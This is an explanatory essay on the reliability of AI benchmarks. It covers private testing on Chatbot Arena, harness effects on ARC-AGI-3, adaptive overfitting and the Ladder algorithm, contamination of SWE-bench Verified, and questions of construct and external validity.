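### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

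*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some developers had tested many variants on the Arena under anonymous names without having to publish every score. It counted 27 private variants from Meta between January and March 2025, in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten from Google. Another 16 on the Arena's separate vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. It found none from academic laboratories. According to the abstract of its NeurIPS version, one provider tested 27 variants before making one model public, which ranked second.

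The Llama 4 entry also differed from the model Meta had released. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly available version.

The size of the advantage from private testing is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper is inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual Elo scale, a model with an 11-point lead would win about 52% of contests, compared with 64% for a 100-point lead.

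An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation confuses finding a better variant with getting a lucky score, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. The distinction is sound. The operators' estimate of the effect of luck is also more credible because it starts from real Arena data. However, a variant that Arena visitors prefer may not be better for other purposes, so even a real gain in rating can mislead.

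Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is correct, but a developer who can withhold scores benefits from this noise. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, finished 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

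LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. But a policy that applies equally to every provider still favours companies with many variants to test. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

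Private tests also give developers access to visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain on the Arena itself.

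The April 30, 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still lets developers test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. Arena now marks the score of a model tested this way as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after its release. The new votes should remove most of the luck from the final rating, but developers can still announce the preliminary score at launch. The policy also doesn't require them to disclose how many variants they tried.

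### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A language model's score can also depend on its harness, the software that passes it information and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model had scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of dropping them, a technique called compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

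In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published results for GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses on the same day. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing context, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%, at different levels of reasoning effort:

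| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting makes a large difference on the Standard harness but hardly matters on the Provider Adapter, so a researcher who used only one harness could draw the wrong general conclusion about the value of extra reasoning.

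OpenAI can reasonably defend its settings, because it trains its models with them and uses them in its products. A customer choosing a product may care more about the second column. But a rival's model might also improve with its own developer's settings, so only the first column compares models under the same settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. That 92-point gap reflects a different harness as well as a different model. With both models on the Standard harness, the gap is 55 points.

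### Comparability against coverage

A shared test makes results comparable but rewards only what it measures, as GLUE rewarded skill at matching two texts. Researchers who choose their own tests can cover more kinds of problem, but they can pick tests that favor their own methods. This trade-off now affects language models too, since Baack and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks highlighted in 2025 model releases were each highlighted by only one developer.

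Recommender systems show why one compulsory test would be a poor solution. Recall suits platforms that need to find a few hundred candidates among millions of items, while NDCG suits those that need to put a short list in the best order. A shared protocol can also spread a mistake. Anyone who had adopted SpectralCF's ready-made split to keep results comparable would have inherited its unusual test set, and Mancino and colleagues warn that reused splits can carry undocumented assumptions from paper to paper.

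A sensible compromise is for researchers to report a common test with fixed settings, then add tests of their own and explain why they chose them. The common protocol should specify details such as the cut-off date, the treatment of new users and the metric for a recommender, or the evaluation harness for a language model. Researchers who choose their additional tests before seeing the results also have less opportunity to select favourable ones.

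A fixed protocol doesn't prevent a developer from testing fifty variants and publishing one. Singh and colleagues therefore want the Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. Readers who knew the number of attempts could discount the best score accordingly. But companies might stop submitting early models if every failure became public. And when a company runs the tests on its own computers, readers have to trust it to disclose them all.

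Third-party testing reduces that dependence, but the tester must also control which results become public. Chatbot Arena was a third party, but it did not have that control when Meta tested its 27 variants there. ARC Prize runs the model itself and labels the results from each harness, which gives readers more information for judging them. Outsiders can also check a paper after publication, as Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues did by running the original code and carefully tuned competing methods under the same evaluation procedure. For 11 of the 18 papers they examined, however, they could not obtain working code and usable data, even after contacting the authors and waiting 30 days.

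## Whether repeated use spoils a test set

A developer who tests fifty variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. A research field can benefit in the same way even if no one withholds results, because researchers read each other's scores and build on the methods that did well. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), some information about the test set passes from each published model to newer ones.

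Textbooks have long warned against reusing test sets. *Datasets* quotes one from 1973 that called it "training on the testing data", and a 2017 edition of another that advises researchers to keep test data in a "vault" until the end of a project. In practice, though, researchers often run tens of thousands of evaluations on a popular test set.

### Three ways a score can mislead

A model may score well on a test set and worse elsewhere for any of these reasons:

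| Problem | Cause | Can it affect a hidden test set? | Do fresh examples from the same source reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive overfitting | Researchers use earlier test scores to design later models | Yes | Yes |
| Contamination | The training data contains test examples or close copies | Only if examples leak | Yes, if the model has not trained on them |
| Failure to carry over | The new data differs from the test data | Yes | No |

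Adaptive overfitting requires only the scores, so hiding the test examples does not prevent it. Contamination requires the examples themselves.

### The guarantee for models fixed in advance

Suppose researchers settle on k models before anyone sees the n test examples. For a single model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured error differs from the true error by more than ε with a probability of at most 2 × exp(−2ε²n). The chance that this happens to at least one of the k models cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). It is therefore at most

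2k × exp(−2ε²n)

as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set out. If we allow a 5% chance of failure and solve for ε, we get

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

With 10,000 test examples and 1,000 models, ln(40,000) is about 10.6, and ε is √(10.6/20,000), or about 0.023. All 1,000 scores therefore lie within 2.3 percentage points of their true values with at least 95% probability. The margin would be 1.4 points for one model and 3.0 points for a million, because the number of models enters the formula only through its logarithm. Adding test examples has a larger effect, and four times as many would halve the margin.

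### Why feedback breaks the guarantee

The union bound requires a list of models that does not depend on the test examples. Once researchers have seen a score, their next model may depend on those examples. One could still fix the list in advance by including every model the researchers might submit after every possible series of scores. But a test of 10,000 examples has 10,001 possible scores, so 10,001⁹⁹⁹ different series could precede the thousandth submission. For a list that long, the formula gives a margin of about 68 points, which is too wide to be useful.

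A useless guarantee does not prove that scores will actually go wrong. Blum and Hardt show that they can with a procedure called the boosting attack. Here it is for a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions:

1. Submit 1,000 files of random answers. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, and most score between 49% and 51%.
2. Keep the files that score 50% or more, which will be about 500 of them.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the kept files give.
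4. Submit these majority answers as the final file.

By luck, the kept files are right on about 50.4% of the questions on average. The vote combines these 500 small advantages, so the final file scores about 57%, although the attacker still knows nothing that would help with a new question. The guarantee holds for the first 1,000 files because the attacker chose them without seeing any scores. It fails only for the last file, which has a gap of 7 points when the guarantee allows at most 2.3.

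Blum and Hardt prove that the gap from this attack grows in proportion to √(k/n), so four times as many submissions roughly double it. For models fixed in advance, the gap grows only with √((log k)/n). Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had earlier studied the more general problem of how to answer many questions from one sample when each question may depend on earlier answers. Other researchers had found that, under a standard assumption about hard computing problems, no efficient method can do this accurately for many more than n² questions.

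### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt avoid that obstacle by asking less of a leaderboard. It only has to report the best score so far accurately, not every score. Their Ladder algorithm works with a fixed step size, such as one percentage point:

1. Measure the new submission's error on the hidden test data.
2. If the error is lower than the last announced best by more than one step, round it to the nearest step and announce it as the new best.
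3. Otherwise, announce the old best again.

Suppose the best announced error is 20%. A submission with an error of 19.6% gets the reply "20%", and its maker learns only that it was not a clear improvement. A submission with an error of 18.7% gets the reply "19%", and the next one then needs an error below 18% to change the best announced error.

This makes the list of possible histories manageable again. With steps of five points, the announced error can fall at most 20 times, however many submissions arrive, so a history consists of a few improvements and long stretches without change. The union bound can then cover every model that might appear. The guarantee is still loose. By the formula in the proof, with 1,000 submissions and 10,000 examples, the announced error could be off by about 16 points, including the five-point step, but a million submissions would raise that only to about 19.

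The algorithm did much better in experiments than this worst case suggests. Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size by running the boosting attack on a simulated competition with 4,000 hidden labels. The attack strongly inflated scores under the usual rules of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, but under the Ladder the bias stayed within the range expected from chance. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder changed the order of the top ten only slightly, and the differences were not statistically significant.

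A competitor with many accounts can weaken this protection if each account has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data sufficient for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### Rebuilding two image test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined whether years of reuse had spoiled two real benchmarks. They made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten categories. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection that its makers had used. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period to the originals and had Mechanical Turk workers check them under the original instructions. They then tested models from about a decade of research.

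Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

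Recht and colleagues divide each drop in accuracy into parts due to adaptive overfitting, differences between the old and new pictures, and chance. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for about one point at most. To separate the other two, they compared earlier and later models. Researchers had tuned the later models against more years of test results, so adaptive overfitting should have made those models lose the most, but they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was close to 1.69 times the old one minus 72.7 points, so a rise from 90% to 95% on the old set went with a rise from 79.4% to 87.9% on the new one.

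That steep line is partly a ceiling effect, because a model with few errors has fewer points to lose. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older method's less than doubled. The order of the models is stronger evidence, and it hardly changed on either benchmark. The ImageNet model that fell from first to third had the same rounded accuracy as the new leader.

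The team's leading explanation is that the new pictures were slightly harder. For each ImageNet picture, they recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed its category. Compared with the original test set, models scored an average of 2 points higher on a set made from the pictures with the most agreement and 12 points lower on the main new set. Choices about which correctly labelled pictures to include can therefore move scores by 14 points. But agreement averaged 73% on the main new set and 71% on the original, so it does not explain why the new pictures were harder. Recht and colleagues also could not rule out a form of adaptive overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same number of points.

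### Kaggle's hidden halves

Kaggle provides cleaner evidence, because it splits each competition's test data at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see only their public scores until the contest ends, and the private scores then decide the winner. Since the split is random, a model that does much better on the public part has probably overfitted to it.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 of these competitions. In all but one of the 34 scored by accuracy, public and private scores matched closely across the whole range of submissions. The exception was a contest on recognising floor surfaces from a robot's sensors, and its organisers confirmed that the public and private parts of the test set were not truly random samples from the same source.

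Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so the team also looked at the top tenth of submissions. In the four largest competitions, the public and private scores of these submissions differed by at most about one point, and in one of the four the private scores were higher. Two smaller contests had substantial gaps. One had only 90 public test examples, and the other had about 4,000 examples from only seven people. There were also more small but statistically significant differences than chance would produce, so the evidence points to very little adaptive overfitting in most contests, rather than none.

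Kaggle limits how often a team may submit, and its contests have a closing date, so these results are weaker evidence about a test set that stays open for ten years. Reusing validation data can also cause problems within a single project. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied automatic searches for a model's best settings, which reuse the same validation data many times, and found at least some overtuning in about 40% of them.

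### Why there was so little overfitting

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says these mild results surprised many specialists, including its own authors. Blum and Hardt had already suggested one reason for them. If researchers publish and build on a model only when it clearly beats the state of the art, they behave roughly as if the Ladder were running. The pressure to beat the record, which can hold back new methods, may therefore also protect the test set.

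Another possible reason is that models resemble each other. Suppose two equally good models differ on 100 of 10,000 test examples, with one right and the other wrong on each. Their scores will typically differ by about 0.1 percentage points through luck alone. If they differed on 2,500 examples, the typical gap would be about 0.5 points. A researcher who tries many similar models therefore has far fewer chances of a lucky score than the number of trials suggests. Recht and colleagues found that the neural networks they tested shared many errors on CIFAR-10.

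Having many categories may also help. The boosting attack works on yes-or-no answers because random guesses are right half the time, and *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites theoretical work showing that overfitting through test set reuse is harder with many classes. These explanations are compatible. Recht and colleagues found little evidence for preferring the Ladder explanation to the one based on a limited range of models, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents those two as partial explanations.

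### When a benchmark reports many scores

The Ladder explanation is weaker for benchmarks that rank models in several ways at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies suites whose users can weight the criteria as they like. Suppose three models are submitted in turn, with error rates on two tasks of 10% and 90% for A, 40% and 40% for B, and 90% and 10% for C. On the mean, B sets a record and C does not. But C is the best model for anyone who cares only about the second task, so its maker also learns that it succeeded.

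More records mean more feedback, and in the worst case, the amount of test data needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria. It levels off on the order of √k, which is also what a leaderboard needs to estimate every submission accurately. The number of criteria needed to reach that level grows only with log k.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked stored results from four language model suites. Each submission was a router, a rule that sends every prompt to one of two language models. They submitted thousands of random routers and combined the successful ones by majority vote. With "single-score" feedback, the attacker learned only when a router set a new record for the overall score. With "multi-task" feedback, the attacker saw a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier router had matched or beaten it on every task. A false winner is a final router that beats all the original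 models on the reused data but not on held-out data.

| Suite | False winners, single-score feedback | False winners, multi-task feedback |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

No final router came first on the held-out data in any trial. This shows that an attacker could produce a false leader on suites of this kind. The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other suites, all designed to exploit the feedback, so it is not evidence that ordinary development produces false leaders. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often developers do this unintentionally.

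### Test answers in the training data

The problem is more direct for language models, because they are trained on huge collections of text that may include the tests. A leaked answer key reveals far more than a leaderboard does. For a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, one score contains at most about 13 bits of information, while the full key contains 10,000.

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming. Each problem comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and its solution has to pass hidden tests. To make the benchmark, software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version, and OpenAI kept 500.

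OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two separate investigations. In one, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or 82 problems:

- In 49 problems, the tests demanded details that the description did not require. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct repair with another name would fail.
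- In 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.
- The other 7 had various faults.

The 138 problems were selected as hard cases, so their 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If they cannot be solved without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%. The state of the art was already 80.9%.

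The other investigation looked for contamination. OpenAI had noticed that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included details from the release notes of the software that later introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 repeatedly prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns, to try to elicit memorized material. All three could reproduce parts of some original repairs or descriptions word for word. Gemini did so for one task from little more than the task's ID number.

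This is convincing evidence that all three models were trained on some of the material. OpenAI does not report how many problems each model had memorized or how many points this added to its score. It does say that models were more likely to solve problems they had been trained on, which makes sense where the tests require an unstated detail found only in the original repair.

### Damage to scores and damage to rankings

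Ordinary reuse seems to have done little harm to image benchmarks and Kaggle contests. For language models, contamination is probably the greater danger to scores, because a model that has memorised an answer can get a question right that it would otherwise have missed. The effect of contamination on rankings depends on how evenly the leaked material is spread among models. If three models with true scores of 70, 68 and 66 all gain eight points, their order stays the same, but if only the second gains eight, it moves into first place with 76. OpenAI's audit did not measure how much exposure differed between companies.

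A direct check for contamination is to write new questions that closely match the old ones and see which models lose points. The new questions may be harder, as the rebuilt ImageNet shows, so a drop alone doesn't prove contamination. If all the models drop by similar amounts, harder questions are a likely cause. Contamination is more likely if one model drops much further than others that had the same score on the old questions.

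Even this check would miss unequal preparation, because extra practice also helps models on new questions of the same kind. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied this problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Reuse can make it worse, since developers know what to prepare for when everyone uses the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found that benchmarks agreed much better once every model had the same preparation. Some of that improvement has causes other than removing the effect of developers aiming at benchmarks. Still, of the effects of preparation and reuse discussed here, unequal preparation has the clearest evidence of disturbing rankings under ordinary conditions.

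### Private, refreshed and new test sets

Keeping test questions private protects them from contamination as long as nobody leaks them. OpenAI points to GDPval, for which experts in various occupations write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, an approach it calls resource-intensive. But outsiders cannot check private questions for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified, and adaptive overfitting remains possible if developers keep receiving scores. Kaggle and the Netflix Prize addressed this overfitting by holding back a separate part of the data for the final ranking, but data held back this way can be used only once.

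Benchmark makers who publish their questions can put them behind a password or add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that developers can search for to remove test material from training data. This takes little effort, but it relies on every developer to filter their data.

Regularly refreshing a test set, as LiveBench does, gives its questions less time to enter training data. However, scores from different editions are not comparable. Even a new ImageNet test set built to match the original closely shifted scores by more than ten points. To compare new models with older ones, researchers have to run the older ones again on each edition, which may be impossible if a company has withdrawn them.

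A new benchmark can also have new faults. After giving up SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found much less contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then withdrew the recommendation. An automated review found that 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, human reviewers found 249, and OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Tests that accept incomplete repairs explain some of these passes, but both reviews found too few such tests to explain them all. The models could have passed the other broken tasks by guessing well or remembering solutions.

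Planning ahead would avoid some of these problems. Recht and colleagues describe how a dataset's makers could collect twice the test data they need, split it at random and withhold one half for several years. The two halves would differ only by chance, so a later comparison would measure the effect of reuse without the doubt about whether the new pictures are harder. They knew of no such reserve for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The public test set would be smaller, and halving its size makes the margin of error about 40% wider. For language models, the makers would also have to write questions that do not already have answers online, since a public programming issue stays public even if the test set's copy is withheld.

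## Whether a benchmark can measure general ability

A test set can be fresh, private and free of errors and still measure something narrower than its name suggests. The problem is most serious for general-purpose benchmarks, which their makers present as measures of a broad ability such as vision or language understanding. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender, Paullada, Denton and Hanna argue that no dataset can measure such an ability.

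### The museum argument

The title refers to a 1974 children's book in which Grover, a Muppet from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. Some rooms are oddly specific, such as the Carrot Room, and others are vague, such as the Tall Hall. In the Hall of Very, Very Light Things, Grover finds a big rock and moves it to the hall for heavy things, although it is light compared with the truck there. The last door is labeled "Everything Else" and leads outside.

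Raji and colleagues compare general-purpose benchmarks to this museum. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every dataset is finite, and particular people made it at a particular time from the material they could get.
2. A general ability such as language understanding has no agreed boundary, so nobody has a complete list of tasks from which to draw a representative sample.
3. A score on the dataset therefore cannot stand for the general ability.

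The first premise is hard to dispute, but it is not enough. An examiner can estimate how many of a dictionary's 50,000 words a pupil can spell by testing 200 of them at random, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The examiner can do this because the dictionary provides a full list to sample from. Nobody can calculate a margin of error for a benchmark of language understanding, because there is no such list for it. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second premise.

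One objection is that a concept without clear boundaries can still be partly measured. Physical fitness has no agreed boundary, but someone who can run, swim and lift more than a neighbour is probably fitter. Raji and colleagues mostly object to presenting benchmarks as measures of general progress, and don't deny that benchmarks are useful. In places they go further, writing that such benchmarks "cannot possibly capture anything representative" of the claims people make about them. That stronger claim is true only if scores on the chosen tasks are poor predictors of performance on other tasks, which researchers can test.

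### How ImageNet and GLUE got their contents

If a benchmark tested a general ability, Raji and colleagues would expect its makers to have chosen the tasks systematically or based on a theory of that ability. They find little sign of this in either of their two main examples.

Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Its first categories came from 12 branches of WordNet, including mammals, vehicles, furniture and fruit. In the 2011 version, 45% of the pictures whose location researchers analysed came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Another team found that searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures, even of ordinary things like spices. Collecting more pictures would not easily fix this imbalance, because ImageNet's makers were already near the limit of what people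 could label by hand.

GLUE's makers started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and dropped some for practical reasons, such as licensing, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. The resulting benchmark has no tasks on pragmatics, the way context affects what a speaker means. It also mixes knowledge of English, which is fairly self-contained and applies to any text, with knowledge of the world, which is unlimited. Raji and colleagues accept that GLUE can show whether a model performs well across its tasks, but they don't consider this the same as understanding language.

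Companies have made broad claims based on benchmark scores. In January 2021, Microsoft called its DeBERTa model's better-than-human score on SuperGLUE "an important milestone toward general AI".

These histories show that the benchmarks' makers did not sample tasks from a defined ability. The scores could still be informative, since even a haphazard collection of tasks might predict how models do elsewhere.

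### A reading test that does not require reading

Construct validity is the extent to which a benchmark measures the concept its makers say it measures. External validity is the extent to which a result on one benchmark holds on other data or in real use. Researchers don't always separate the two, and Raji and colleagues call construct validity "an external validity issue". But the two need different evidence. A researcher has to check construct validity by finding out what a model needs in order to score well, and external validity by trying the same models or methods on other data or in real use.

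Each passage in the Children's Book Test consists of 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book. The question is the next sentence with one word missing, which the model chooses from ten candidates. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on this and other reading tests, then on altered versions of the data. In the "question only" version, they replaced the passage with gibberish that still contained the candidate answers. In the "passage only" version, they kept the passage and its answer but replaced the question with a random one.

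| Test | Normal data (%) | Question only (%) | Passage only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, missing prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What (news articles) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN (news articles) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

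The first two rows come from one kind of model, the next three from another and the last from a third. SQuAD's figures measure overlap with the correct answer, and the others measure accuracy. Figures are therefore comparable only within a row.

On missing verbs, the model scored three points higher without a readable passage. The rest of a sentence often rules out most verbs, so a model can do well without the passage. A good score on this part is therefore no evidence that a model can read a story, and its construct validity as a reading test is poor. The model with normal data may have used the passage, but it could have scored as well by ignoring it. The part with missing names is a better test of reading, since the model scores 24 points higher with the passage. On SQuAD, a model without the passage gets almost nothing right.

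A test such as SQuAD can require reading and still have limited external validity, meaning that its scores are a poor predictor of performance on other kinds of text. Liao, Taori and colleagues mention in *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021) that models trained for SQuAD performed poorly on questions about Amazon reviews and Reddit posts. Conversely, skill at guessing verbs might carry over well to other missing-word tests without being skill at reading, although Kaushik and Lipton did not test this.

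Tests written for people can have the same weakness. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2023) found that automated systems used world knowledge to do significantly better than chance with only part of the passage, or none of it.

However, a correct answer from incomplete input doesn't always indicate a flaw. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice benchmarks, distinguishes two ways a model can answer from the options alone. The model may pick the odd one out, which avoids the intended task. Or it may infer the question from the options and answer that, which is much closer to what the test's makers wanted. To tell these apart, *BenchMarker* prompts models to reason step by step, choose an option and then guess the missing question. A reading test is still flawed if a model can answer by inferring the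 question, though, because the model hasn't read the passage.

### Whether progress on ImageNet carries over

The rebuilt ImageNet test set left the order of the models almost unchanged, but its pictures came from Flickr, as many of the originals did. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tried a harder check of external validity. They took 19 models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, trained them further on six datasets that people had collected for practical purposes, and tuned the settings extensively. These are the results for models above 70% on ImageNet, with every score on a scale from 0 to 100:

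| Dataset | Task | Gain per 10 points on ImageNet | Correlation with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Locating proteins in microscope images | 2.9 | 0.26 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Identifying wild animals | 1.1 | 0.17 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Detecting skin cancer | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Diagnosing plant diseases | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| APTOS 2019 | Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 | 0.06 |
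| EuroSAT | Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.0 | 0.05 |

On four of the six datasets, a better ImageNet model brought almost no improvement. For EuroSAT, this is probably because the task was nearly solved, with most models scoring above 99%. The eye disease models still had room to improve, so the same explanation does not apply to them. Fang and colleagues gained at least 3 points on the same scale there with measures such as extra training data, larger images and artificially varied pictures.

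These results contrast with a 2019 study led by Simon Kornblith, which found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy consistently did better on 12 other image datasets. All 12 contained pictures from the web, like ImageNet. Fang and colleagues reproduced the earlier result for one, CIFAR-10, with their own procedure, so a difference in method probably doesn't explain the contrast. Their explanation is that ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on other web pictures better than on images from clinics, microscopes or satellites.

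Over the full range of models, starting with AlexNet, higher ImageNet accuracy went with better results on the practical datasets, and the relationship weakened only among the later models. The study therefore does not show that ImageNet progress was useless. Restricting the comparison to models above 70% ImageNet accuracy also lowers the correlations somewhat, because accuracy varies less among those models. The 19 models differed mainly in design, and a large version of CLIP, a model trained on much more varied web data, beat all of them on four of the six datasets. The finding is therefore strongest for better designs trained on the same pictures, the kind of progress that ImageNet competition rewarded most.

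### What reviews of many benchmarks found

Single cases cannot show how common these problems are. Liao and colleagues collected 107 papers on evaluation methods in fields such as vision, language and recommender systems, and sorted the failures into two groups. Internal failures arise within one benchmark and include inconsistent code, errors in the test set, overfitting through reuse and weak baselines. External failures arise between a benchmark and the broader task it represents, for instance when its metric or data doesn't match the task.

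Liao and colleagues give the example of a program for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Most of the positive training images showed a chest drain, which is used to treat the condition. The program could score well by spotting the drain, but it often failed on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis matters most. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20% on clinically relevant cases. Liao and colleagues treat this as an external failure. By the definitions above, it is also a failure of construct validity, because a high score could come from detecting drains instead of collapsed lungs.

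Most of the 107 papers were written to report problems, so they show that the same failures recur across fields but not how often benchmarks fail. Liao and colleagues also randomly sampled 103 benchmarking papers from 2016 to 2021 and found that more than 65% used three datasets or fewer. So few datasets may be enough for a narrow task, but they are weak evidence for a claim about vision or language in general.

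For language models, the largest check is Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 with the right keywords in the title or abstract. A language model screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers then answered the same 21 questions about each one. The main counts include:

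| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The authors defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| They gave evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| At least some of the tasks were artificial | 40.7% |
| They compared the results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| They used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| They used complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |

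The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, which supports the premise that many abilities have no agreed boundary. But they considered the other 52.2% widely agreed upon, so the premise does not apply to every benchmark.

They also found that 12.3% of the benchmarks relied only on data that was easy to obtain, and another 27.0% relied on it in part. Using such data can distort a test in ways its makers didn't intend. For example, examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand for a mathematics exam that bans calculators. A model's score on such an exam may not predict how it handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

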